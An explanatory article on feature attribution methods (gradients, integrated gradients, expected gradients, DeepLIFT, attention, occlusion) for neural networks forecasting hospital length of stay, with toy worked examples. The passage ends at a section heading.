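# Feature attribution for neural networks that predict length of stay: methods, faithfulness and use by clinicians

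## What does a length-of-stay network predict, and what would explain its forecast?

Length of stay is the time from a patient's admission to discharge or death. Hospitals try to forecast it because beds and staff are limited, and long stays are expensive and carry risks such as infections caught on the ward. The forecast can come from a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers so that the network's outputs are close to what happened to past patients. The inputs come from the electronic health record, which stores a patient's measurements, laboratory results, treatments, diagnosis codes and notes. The output is a figure, such as 6.3 days, and a doctor cannot tell from it which of several thousand inputs produced it. Feature attribution methods give each input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction.

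Much of the research concerns intensive care units (ICUs), which treat patients who need life support or constant monitoring. ICU beds are scarce, and the monitors produce data around the clock. In *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction*, Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland (2021) cite an estimate that length of stay accounts for 85 to 90% of the variation in hospital costs between patients in the United States.

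### Total stay, remaining stay and the form of the target

Total length of stay is one number per admission. Remaining length of stay is the time left at the moment of the forecast, so it shrinks as the stay goes on. A patient who will spend five days in the unit has four days left after the first day and one day left after the fourth.

Total and remaining length of stay both have a long tail. Most patients leave quickly and a few stay for weeks, which pulls the mean well above the median. In eICU, a database of stays from 208 care centres in the United States, Rocheteau and colleagues found a mean total stay of 3.01 days and a median of 1.82. The remaining stay had a mean of 3.47 days and a median of 1.67. Its mean is higher than that of the total stay because it is measured at every hour, so longer stays count more heavily. A patient who stays for two weeks contributes over three hundred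 values, while one who leaves after a day contributes about twenty. The same thing happens outside intensive care. In four Oxfordshire hospitals, Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, found a median stay of 2.2 days when each emergency admission counted once, and a median future stay of 5.9 days when each day in hospital counted once.

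A network can predict length of stay as a number of days, as a yes or no about a threshold (such as whether the stay will exceed 7 days), or as one of a set of bins. *MILM* (2026), a study of language models applied to intensive care records, sets the threshold at 96 hours. *DeVisE* (2025), which tests medical language models, uses four bins that run from 24–38 hours up to 113–657 hours. Rocheteau and colleagues object that thresholds and bins make predictions less useful, while Wei and colleagues defend their four bins on the grounds that hospital operations need to distinguish between short, moderate and prolonged stays.

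The choice of what to predict also changes what there is to explain. Suppose a network predicts length of stay in days, and a ventilator setting raises its forecast for one patient from 9 days to 14. The setting accounts for 5 days of that forecast. If the network instead predicted the chance of staying beyond 7 days, the same setting might have almost no effect, because the patient was already expected to stay longer than that.

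Deaths complicate every version of the prediction target. Rocheteau and colleagues end the stay when the patient is discharged or dies, so a patient who dies on the second day has a short stay. *MILM* puts every death in the long-stay class. *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay* (Santos, Resende and colleagues, 2025) notes that sicker patients tend to stay longer, but the very sickest may die early and lower the average. A sign of severe illness can therefore raise or lower a forecast, and readers need to know how the target treats death before they call an attribution's direction wrong.

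### Who uses the forecast

For a ward clinician thinking about one patient, the useful facts are how long that patient is likely to stay and whether the forecast for that patient can be trusted.

A discharge planner wants to know which patients to start work on early, because arranging social care or getting medicines prescribed takes time, and the bed stays occupied meanwhile. NHS England's *Using machine learning to identify patients at risk* describes a prototype for this purpose at Gloucestershire Hospitals, where patients who stay more than 21 days make up about 4% of admissions and 34% of bed use. The prototype assigns each arriving patient a risk score from 1 to 5, and it identified about two thirds of the long stayers. A planner would want an explanation to point to something they can act on, which an attribution is not guaranteed to do.

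A bed manager cares about the total number of free beds, which may come out right even if the forecast is a day too long for one patient and a day too short for another. Rocheteau and colleagues simulated this with 500 imaginary units of 16 patients each. Beyond the first day, their network underestimated the number of patients still in the unit by about 0.8.

All three now depend largely on clinicians' own estimates, which are not very good. Rocheteau and colleagues cite an average clinician error of 3.82 days. That figure comes from *Physicians' Ability to Predict Hospital Length of Stay* (Mak, Grant and colleagues, 2012), in which emergency physicians estimated the whole hospital stay of patients they were admitting, so it does not describe intensive care. Across 431 patients, the physicians predicted an average stay of 3.86 days and the actual average was 5.62, a mean underestimate of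 1.76 days. The 3.82 appears in a table, labelled as a mean difference. It is probably the average size of the error regardless of direction, since otherwise it would contradict the 1.76, but the paper does not state this.

For intensive care itself, Santos and colleagues collected physicians' predictions at admission for 555 stays in three Brazilian units. The predictions correlated with the actual stays at only 0.34. Sorted into under 2 days, 2 to 5 days and over 5 days, about 60% were right; guessing the middle group for everybody would have been right 49% of the time. (They also report a mean absolute error of 4.11 days, but it belongs to a regression line fitted to the physicians' estimates and not to the estimates themselves.)

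Clinicians in Oxfordshire named the correct day of discharge in 41.2% of predictions for planned admissions and 21.2% for emergency admissions. More than half of the emergency predictions gave a date that was too early. *Predictors of acute admission of more than 48 hours duration*, a study of 730 patients admitted through one emergency department, also found that every group of staff tended to underestimate the stay, although senior physicians were 77% accurate.

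Wei and colleagues also ran a model on the same patients at the same times, so that it could be compared fairly with the clinicians. For emergency admissions, the model chose the right one of four bins 44.2% of the time, and the clinicians did so 40.2% of the time. There was no significant difference for planned admissions. The model's advantage was in long stays. Among emergency patients who stayed more than 14 days, the model placed 36.7% in the right bin and clinicians placed 2.2%. But clinicians had recorded predictions for only 3 to 5% of admissions, and those patients were older and stayed longer than most.

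### From record to input

A network needs numbers in a fixed arrangement, but a hospital record contains entries made at irregular times. Researchers usually convert the record into an hourly grid, with a row for each variable (such as heart rate, blood potassium or ventilator pressure) and a column for each hour since admission.

Most cells in such a grid start out empty. In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that, across 400 eICU stays, the recorded heart rate changes in 57% of hours, but creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail, changes in only 4%. Rocheteau and colleagues fill each gap with the last recorded value. They prefer this to interpolating between two measurements because interpolation would use a later value that a clinician at the bedside doesn't have yet.

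When values are carried forward, a potassium level from yesterday morning looks the same as one from ten minutes ago. Rocheteau and colleagues therefore pair each value with a decay indicator, equal to $0.75^j$ when $j$ hours have passed since the measurement. A fresh value has an indicator of 1, a six-hour-old value about 0.18, and a day-old value about 0.001. Li and colleagues take a simpler approach, using a mask to mark the hours in which staff measured each physiological variable. Both methods give the network information about what the staff did as well as about the patient's body. *MILM* also includes tests whose results have not yet come back, since the order alone may be informative.

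Two other kinds of input are not part of the grid. Static features, such as age, keep one value for the whole stay. Diagnosis codes typically enter as a long row of zeros and ones, with a one for each condition the patient has. Staff often record these codes late, so they can give the network information that was not available at the time of the forecast. The diagnosis categories that Wei and colleagues used were recorded at discharge, and Rocheteau and colleagues left diagnoses out of their second dataset because the timestamps were unreliable.

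Rocheteau and colleagues use 87 hourly variables from eICU. Each variable has a value and a decay indicator for every hour, so after 24 hours the input contains 87 × 24 × 2 = 4,176 numbers, not counting the static features and diagnoses. An attribution method can assign a share of the forecast to each of these numbers.

### The Temporal Pointwise Convolution network

The real example throughout is Temporal Pointwise Convolution (TPC), the network that Rocheteau and colleagues built on these inputs. They trained and tested it on 146,671 eICU stays and, separately, on 69,609 stays from MIMIC-IV, a database from one hospital in Boston. In each database, they used data from 70% of the patients for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test. TPC forecasts the remaining stay every hour, starting five hours after admission.

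Each layer does two things side by side. The temporal part takes one variable at a time and computes weighted sums over its recent past:

$$(f * h)(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f[j]\, h_{t-d(j-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the variable's history, $f$ is the set of weights learned in training, $k$ is the number of time points in the sum and $d$ is the gap between them in hours. With $k = 3$ and $d = 2$, the sum covers the current value and the values from two and four hours ago, which is enough to detect a rise or fall. The gap grows by an hour with each layer, so later layers cover longer trends. Each variable has its own weights because heart rate and a daily blood test change at very different rates.

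The pointwise part combines variables within a single hour. Doctors do something similar when they assess the lungs by the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supplied, which is more informative than either number alone. Each layer also receives the original values, so that they are not lost in earlier processing. After the last layer, the network adds the static features and diagnoses and computes a single number of days.

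Training requires a measure of how bad an error is. The common choice is the squared difference in days, but a forecast that is 5 days too long then incurs the same penalty of 25 whether the true figure is 2 days or 30. Rocheteau and colleagues use the squared difference of logarithms instead:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\log \hat{y}_t - \log y_t)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast at hour $t$, $y_t$ the true remaining stay and $T$ the number of forecasts. Predicting 7 days when the truth is 2 now costs about 1.57, and predicting 35 when the truth is 30 costs about 0.02. What counts is the proportion. On eICU this change alone cut the average error from 2.21 days to 1.78.

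Rocheteau and colleagues compared TPC with three other methods. The first always predicts the median of the training data. The second is a Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM), which processes the record one hour at a time and had been the usual choice for this task. The third is a Transformer, the design behind most language models. The table gives the mean absolute error in days.

| Model | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
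|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 2.76 | 4.60 |
| LSTM | 2.39 | 3.68 |
| Transformer | 2.36 | 3.62 |
| TPC | 1.78 | 2.39 |
| TPC, trained to predict death as well | 1.55 | 2.28 |

The model's error is about a quarter lower than the LSTM's on eICU and a third lower on MIMIC-IV. Most of this improvement comes from trends, since the eICU error was 1.91 days with only the temporal part and 2.68 days with only the pointwise part, which is barely better than predicting the median. Removing the decay indicators from the full model raised its error to 1.84 days. Removing the diagnoses made no difference, perhaps because the measurements already reflect the conditions that matter.

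The forecast is still inaccurate by everyday standards. The version with an error of 1.78 days is wrong by 63.5% of the true remaining stay on average, and it accounts for 27% of the variance in days. Its reliability also varies considerably between patients. An attribution can describe exactly how the network reached a forecast even when that forecast is wrong, such as 6.3 days for a patient who goes home the next day.

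Newer designs have followed TPC, which dates from 2021, but it is hard to say whether they perform better because later work has tended to change the prediction task. *Bridging Graph and State-Space Modeling for Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay* (Zi, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of TPC's three creators, describes a network that links each patient to similar patients and reaches a mean error of 1.88 days on a later release of MIMIC-IV. This figure is not comparable with TPC's 2.39 days, because the newer network predicts the total stay once, from the first 48 hours, while TPC predicts the remaining stay every hour.

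A more telling comparison is with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and uses no neural network. On Zi and colleagues' task, XGBoost had an error of 1.96 days, about two hours worse than the new network, though the network had a wider lead in explained variance (43% against 32%). In Oxfordshire, XGBoost did slightly better than the neural networks. Li and colleagues found that boosted trees also beat their 2026 Transformer at the related task of forecasting when vital signs would cross a set level. So a hospital that wants a length-of-stay forecast does not obviously need a neural network, and anyone who chooses one takes on the work of explaining it.

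### What an attribution is

A real network is too big to check by hand, so a toy network will stand beside TPC from here on. It has two inputs: $v$ for mechanical ventilation and $c$ for raised creatinine, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Its forecast is

$$\text{days} = 2 + 4 \times \max(0,\; 2v + c - 1)$$

| Patient | $v$ | $c$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2 days |
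| Raised creatinine only | 0 | 1 | 2 days |
| Ventilation only | 1 | 0 | 6 days |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 10 days |

The "max" is the same kind of switch that TPC has inside its layers. While $2v + c$ is below 1, the forecast stays at 2 days, and small changes in either input don't affect it. Above 1, any increase in either input changes the forecast.

The patient with both problems has a forecast of 10 days. How much ventilation contributed to that forecast depends on the baseline, the reference input with which the patient is compared. If the baseline is the patient with neither problem, there are 8 days to explain. Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the features' contributions add up to exactly that difference. If the baseline is instead the patient on ventilation alone, only 4 days are left to explain, and creatinine accounts for all of them because both patients are ventilated.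 For TPC, Rocheteau and colleagues used the mean value of every feature as the baseline, so they compared each patient with an average patient who may resemble nobody in the unit.

Fixing the baseline does not determine how to divide the 8 days among the inputs. Raised creatinine adds nothing for a patient who is breathing unaided and 4 days for a patient on a ventilator. No single number for creatinine can express both effects, so every attribution method involves a compromise, and the compromise differs between methods.

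Such shares of one patient's forecast are called a local attribution. A global attribution summarises many patients, usually by averaging. Rocheteau and colleagues computed local attributions for one forecast per patient, at 24 hours, and averaged their absolute values. The resulting ranking shows which variables moved the forecasts most, but not whether they made them longer or shorter. It also depends on which patients are in the sample. In a unit with no ventilated patients, creatinine would score zero on the toy network, no matter how many patients had failing kidneys.

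The patient with only raised creatinine shows how an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. An attribution is plausible if it matches what clinicians would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Most clinicians would expect failing kidneys to prolong a stay, so attributing 2 days to creatinine would be plausible. It would also be false, because the toy network forecasts 2 days for this patient with or without the raised creatinine. The faithful attribution is therefore zero. A clinician might well find that strange, and would be right to, but the fault is in the network, and the plausible attribution would have hidden it.

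Faithfulness concerns the forecast, not the causes of the stay. Setting $v$ to 0 for the patient with both problems lowers the toy forecast from 10 days to 2, but that doesn't mean switching off the ventilator would send the patient home sooner. Ventilation is associated with long stays because the patients who need it are very ill. Li and colleagues describe the general problem, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The sickest patients get the treatment, so a treatment that helps can look harmful in the records. Some causes are not recorded. Wei and colleagues found that their forecasts for emergency patients got worse after a week in hospital, when discharge often depends on whether social care is available outside. Their data scarcely covered social care, and an attribution method cannot attribute any of the forecast to something that was not an input.

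## How do gradient-based methods find the important inputs?

To train a neural network, software calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would change its error. The same kind of calculation, continued back to the inputs, gives the rate at which the forecast would change with each measurement. Together these rates are the gradient. For TPC at 24 hours, one forward pass through the network and one backward pass produce all 4,176 rates, while changing the inputs one at a time would take thousands of forward passes. The gradient is therefore a starting point that is quick to compute, but it is a poor attribution by itself.

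### The gradient and gradient times input

For a network $F$ and a patient's data $x$, the plain gradient gives input $i$ the score

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the toy patient with both ventilation and raised creatinine, the scores are 8 for $v$ and 4 for $c$. Lowering $v$ by 0.01 would shorten the predicted stay by 0.08 days, and lowering $c$ by 0.01 would shorten it by 0.04 days.

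Each gradient is the rate at which the forecast changes with an input, not that input's share of the forecast, so it depends on the input's units. Creatinine's gradient is 88 times larger when the laboratory reports milligrams per decilitre than when it reports micromoles per litre, although the patient and the forecast are the same. A diagnosis code is always 0 or 1, so its gradient measures the effect of a tiny change that no record could contain.

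Saturation is a more serious problem. Suppose a network's forecast rises with creatinine up to some level and then stays flat. For a patient far above that level, the gradient is zero even though the high creatinine is the reason for the long forecast. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. The gradient therefore fails a requirement they call sensitivity. They argue that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

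Multiplying the gradient by the input's own value costs no extra passes:

$$x_i \times \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input cancels the input's units, so the score is in days. Saturation remains a problem, because a zero gradient still gives a score of zero. An input of zero also scores zero whatever its gradient, so the absence of a diagnosis, coded as zero, always scores zero, even if it shortened the forecast considerably.

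For the toy patient with both problems, gradient times input attributes 8 days to ventilation and 4 to creatinine. These sum to 12 days, but the forecast is only 8 days above the baseline for a patient with neither problem. Once the switch is on, the network adds $4 \times (2v + c - 1) = 8v + 4c - 4$ days, and gradient times input omits the $-4$, which comes from the threshold.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this makes attributions jump at a threshold. A toy patient with $v = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$ is just past the threshold, with a forecast of 2.08 days. Gradient times input attributes 4 days to ventilation, although the total rise in the forecast is only 0.08 days. If $v$ falls to 0.48, both attributions drop to zero.

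### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with both saturation and thresholds by adding up the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the patient. If $x'$ is the baseline, the integrated gradient for input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient, and the integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. Rocheteau and colleagues used this method for TPC.

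On the toy network, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes through imaginary patients with $v = c = \alpha$. The switch stays off until $2\alpha + \alpha = 1$, a third of the way along. Both gradients are zero up to that point. After it, the gradient is 8 for ventilation and 4 for creatinine, so ventilation gets $8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 5.33$ days and creatinine gets $4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2.67$ days. The two attributions sum to 8 days, the amount by which the forecast rose.

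Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It holds for practically any network, for the same reason that adding up the slopes along a path gives the height climbed. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input differs from the baseline, that input must receive the whole difference in output.

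Software approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 points on the toy network, 14 fall where the switch is on, which gives attributions of 5.6 and 2.8 days. These add up to 8.4 instead of 8, and a user who sees this discrepancy knows to add more points.

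Different paths can divide the same 8 days differently and still satisfy completeness. Raising ventilation fully before creatinine gives each input 4 days, while raising creatinine first gives ventilation all 8. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the forecast, and both have the same value and the same baseline, they should get the same attribution. Among single paths, only the straight line guarantees this. It is a sensible convention, but ventilation and creatinine are not interchangeable in the toy network, so symmetry alone does not show that 5.33 days for ventilation and 2.67 for creatinine are the right attributions for this patient.

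### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients depend on a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid having to pick one by averaging over baselines drawn from the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

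Here $D$ is the set of patients, and $U(0,1)$ means that every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each sample uses a random patient from $D$ and a random point on the line from that patient to the one whose forecast is being explained, and requires one forward and one backward pass. Apart from sampling error, the attributions sum to the difference between the explained patient's forecast and the average forecast over $D$.

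Suppose the four toy patients are equally common, so that the average forecast is 5 days. The forecast for the patient with both problems is 5 days above that average. Against the patient with neither problem, ventilation gets 5.33 days and creatinine gets 2.67, as before. Against the patient with only raised creatinine, ventilation gets 8 days and creatinine gets none. Against the patient on ventilation alone, creatinine gets 4 days and ventilation gets none. Against an identical patient, both get zero. Averaged over the four comparisons, ventilation gets 3.33 days and creatinine gets 1.67. Both shares are smaller than before because some patients in the comparison group have the same problem.

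Erion and colleagues tested whether the methods found the important features in synthetic data. Expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, but mostly by small margins, so its main advantage is that users don't have to justify the choice of a single baseline.

Software libraries offer a similar method called GradientSHAP. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) describes it as also adding random noise to the patient's data before computing the gradients. Because both methods sample at random, two runs on the same patient can give slightly different numbers, so a careful user would report how many samples they took.

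### DeepLIFT and implementation invariance

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, aims for the benefits of a baseline without hundreds of passes. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the patient, and records the value going into and out of every switch. In the backward pass, it replaces each switch's gradient with a ratio:

$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

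where $f$ is the switch, $z$ its input for the patient and $\bar z$ its input for the baseline. This is the Rescale rule. Multiplying the resulting slopes by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the attributions.

In the toy network, the switch's input goes from $-1$ at the baseline to 2 for the patient, and its output goes from 0 to 2. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is $\tfrac{2}{3}$, so DeepLIFT also gives 5.33 and 2.67 days. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation to integrated gradients, especially for simple networks.

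The approximation fails in networks that multiply signals together, as LSTMs do in their gates. If two signals both rise from 0 to 1, their product rises by 1, but the rule as Ancona and colleagues write it attributes the full rise to each signal, for a total of 2. This breaks completeness, which matters for length-of-stay forecasts from LSTMs.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even without gates. They argue that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same attributions, however they compute that output, a property called implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfy it because the gradient depends only on how the output varies with the inputs, but DeepLIFT does not, because its ratios depend on how the network arranges its switches.

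The toy network can show this. The following formula gives the same forecast as the original for every patient:

$$\text{days} = 2 + 4\left[\max(0,\, 2v-1) + \max(0,\; c - \max(0,\, 1-2v))\right]$$

Integrated gradients still give 5.33 and 2.67, but DeepLIFT now gives 6 and 2. Creatinine passes through only one switch, whose input is $c - \max(0, 1-2v)$. Between the baseline and the patient, this input rises from $-1$ to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and creatinine gets $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ days. This ratio is too low because the input rises three times as fast in the first half of the path as in the second, so the switch turns on after a third of the way. If the input rose steadily, the switch would turn on halfway and a ratio of one half would be right.

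| Method | Ventilation (days) | Creatinine (days) | Sum | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1 forward, 1 back |
| Integrated gradients | 5.33 | 2.67 | 8 | usually 20 to 300 of each |
| Expected gradients, four baselines | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 1 of each per sample |
| DeepLIFT | 5.33 | 2.67 | 8 | 2 forward, 1 back |
| DeepLIFT, rewritten network | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 forward, 1 back |

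Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could produce either of two equivalent networks by chance, so a hospital could get different explanations for identical forecasts. Exact equivalence is probably rare among networks trained on real records. But part of a DeepLIFT score may still reflect the network's internal structure, and a reader can't tell from the score how much.

### Attention weights as explanations

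Some networks produce numbers that look like attributions while they compute the forecast. For example, an attention layer takes a weighted average over several items, such as hospital visits, hours or words. The network calculates new weights for each patient, and they add up to 1. A large weight does not necessarily mean that the input is important.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network for health records around this idea and used it to predict heart failure from the visits of 263,683 patients. RETAIN works through the visits from the latest to the earliest. One part computes a weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit $j$, and another computes a list of weights $\beta_j$ for the components of that visit's representation. Choi and colleagues do not treat $\alpha_j$ as the explanation, since it can show which visit was influential but not why. They calculate the contribution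 of variable $k$ at visit $j$ as

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W (\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

where $x_{j,k}$ is the variable's value, $E_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the variable inside the network, $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item and $W$ holds the weights of the last layer. Together with a constant, these contributions add up exactly to the network's score before it becomes a probability. But the formula holds $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ fixed, and both depend on the patient's data. If a new diagnosis raises the weight on its whole visit, the formula credits the increase to everything recorded at that visit.

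Transformers make raw attention weights harder to interpret because they stack several attention layers, each with several sets of weights. After the first layer, the network's representation of hour 10 already contains information from other hours, so a large weight on hour 10 in a later layer is not a weight on that hour's measurements alone.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights in networks that classify text or answer questions about it. Two tasks, detecting a diagnosis of diabetes and distinguishing chronic from acute anaemia, used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the MIMIC database. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM below the attention layer, the average correlation was 0.38 to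 0.47 on the medical tasks. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention, it was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Much of the disagreement between the rankings therefore seems to arise because the LSTM combines information from different words.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and often found them. In a negative film review, the network put most weight on the word "waste". Moving the weight to "was" gave practically the same prediction. They concluded that showing the original weights would mislead anyone who took "waste" to be responsible for the prediction.

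In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion drawn from the substituted weights. They argue that the network learned its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in weights it would never compute reveals little about the network as trained. They add that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

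They also tested whether the attention weights improve the LSTM's predictions. When they trained the LSTM with equal weights on every word, its score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia (a perfect score is 1). On two news tasks the score barely changed, so the weights there could hardly explain the predictions. They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. Its diabetes score was 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.

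The medical results do not all favour attention, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original. Its attention weights were much less useful to the simpler network on diabetes, with a score of 0.503, but as useful as the originals on anaemia (0.932 against 0.931). When they retrained the ordinary diabetes network from new random starting points, the attention weights for patients without diabetes varied considerably. Wiegreffe and Pinter use this variation to show that the substituted weights of Jain and Wallace are less remarkable than they look. The variation is also a problem for clinicians, because the same model, once retrained, could highlight a different part of the same patient's record.

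*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the dispute unlikely to end soon. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. The weak correlations, which neither side disputes, are the more relevant evidence for deciding which inputs moved a forecast. Attention weights can carry information about importance, but a user has to check this for each network and task.

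Chefer and colleagues (2021) combine attention with the gradient. A large attention weight does not affect the output if later layers do not use what it passes on, so their method weights the attention maps by their gradients, which measure how strongly the output depends on each attention weight. It then aggregates the maps into one score per input. In a benchmark on MIMIC-IV that included length of stay, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this method more faithful than integrated gradients in four of six comparisons, and about 15 times faster. But the method needs a network with attention layers, which TPC lacks. It also has no baseline, so its scores do not divide a number of days among the inputs.

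Fan and colleagues also describe how attention can make ordinary gradient methods underestimate an input's importance. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when one falls, the others rise and can compensate for the loss. GIM, a method developed for large language models, changes how gradients pass through the attention layer to correct for this. On the clinical tasks, it showed no advantage over the other methods.

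### Scoring hours before variables

Each updated forecast needs a new attribution. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) compared attributions at neighbouring time steps for two patients, using a network that predicts circulatory failure from 231 variables and updates its prediction every five minutes. Attributions from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP changed markedly within five minutes, although both patients were already in circulatory failure. Nearly all of the attribution also fell on the current time step rather than on earlier measurements.

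Yadav and Subbian regard this as a failure of the methods, but the evidence comes from only two patients, and the pattern might be faithful. A network could depend mostly on the latest values, especially if each value is carried forward from earlier measurements. Synthetic data can help test this because the researcher decides where the signal is.

Ismail and colleagues built a dataset with 50 variables over 50 time steps and put a signal in a known block of cells. They trained several kinds of network to over 95% accuracy and applied ten attribution methods. The methods generally found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly every variable, including those without the signal. Many of the methods did little better than a random ranking. In a length-of-stay forecast, such an attribution might correctly identify the sixth hour as important but fail to show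 whether ventilator pressure or potassium mattered in that hour. A network may also not use some of the cells that carry the signal, so a low score for those cells is not always an error in the method.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method $R$. It first sets all the variables in hour $t$ to zero, computes the attributions again and adds up how much they changed across the whole grid:

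$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} \left| R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X_{\setminus t}) \right|$$

Here $X$ is the patient's grid, $X_{\setminus t}$ is the same grid with hour $t$ set to zero, and $i$ and $s$ run over all variables and hours. If $\Delta_t$ is above a chosen threshold, the method does the same for each variable separately to get a second score, $\Delta_i$. The final score for variable $i$ at hour $t$ is $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$, and every variable in an hour below the threshold scores zero. (The published algorithm is ambiguous about the second step: its wording refers to masking the variable in one hour, but its formula sets the variable to zero in every hour.)

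Ismail and colleagues tested this on a temporal convolutional network, the same type of network as TPC's temporal part. They scored how well the attributions matched the block that carried the signal, with 1 being perfect. Rescaling raised the plain gradient's score from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was always in the same place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. This is a real improvement, but the attributions are still far from accurate. The original problem might affect TPC less because its temporal part processes each variable separately, though its pointwise part mixes them again in every layer.

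Rescaling also loses much of the speed that makes gradient-based methods attractive. For a 24-hour TPC record with 87 variables, the first step requires 24 new sets of attributions. If five hours pass the threshold and the second step masks one variable in one hour at a time, the second step requires another 435 sets. With integrated gradients at 50 points per set, explaining one forecast would take about 23,000 forward and backward passes.

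## How do perturbation methods find the important inputs?

Perturbation methods alter part of the patient's record, run the network again and attribute the difference in the forecast to that part. The change they make is larger than the tiny one whose effect a gradient gives. Most of these methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models such as XGBoost, whose decision trees have no useful gradient. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods share the idea of removing features and measuring the effect. They differ in how they remove a feature, what they measure afterwards (such as one patient's forecast or the average error) and how they turn the results into a score for each feature.

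### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with a neutral value and records the change in the forecast:

$$F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the patient's data with input $i$ replaced. *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) used occlusion to interpret an LSTM that predicts when intensive care patients will start or stop treatments such as ventilation.

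The toy patient with both problems has a forecast of 10 days. Setting $v$ to 0 lowers it to 2 days, so the method attributes 8 days to ventilation. Setting $c$ to 0 instead lowers it to 6 days, so the method attributes 4 days to creatinine. The two attributions add up to 12 days, although the forecast is only 8 days above the baseline.

The extra 4 days arise because occlusion counts the interaction twice. Ventilation alone adds 4 days and creatinine alone adds none, but together they add 8. Removing either input removes the 4 days that depend on both, so occlusion attributes those 4 days in full to each input.

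Inputs that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. Suppose a network forecasts $2 + 4 \times \max(v, c)$ days. The forecast for a patient with both problems is 6 days, and removing either input alone doesn't change it. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of zero, although together they add 4 days. Health records contain many near-duplicates, such as creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail.

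Gradient times input gave the first patient the same 8 and 4 days as occlusion, because the switch stays on until the end of both removals. The two methods differ near the threshold. For the patient with $v = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$, gradient times input attributes 4 days to ventilation, while occlusion attributes 0.08 days, which is how much the forecast falls when ventilation is removed.

On an hourly grid, occluding one cell removes little information because the hours on either side usually hold a similar value. Users therefore occlude a block of hours at a time. Yadav and Subbian point out that users must choose the block length without knowing how long the important episode lasted. Short blocks also take many model runs because each of Yadav and Subbian's week-long records has 465,696 cells.

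### Feature permutation

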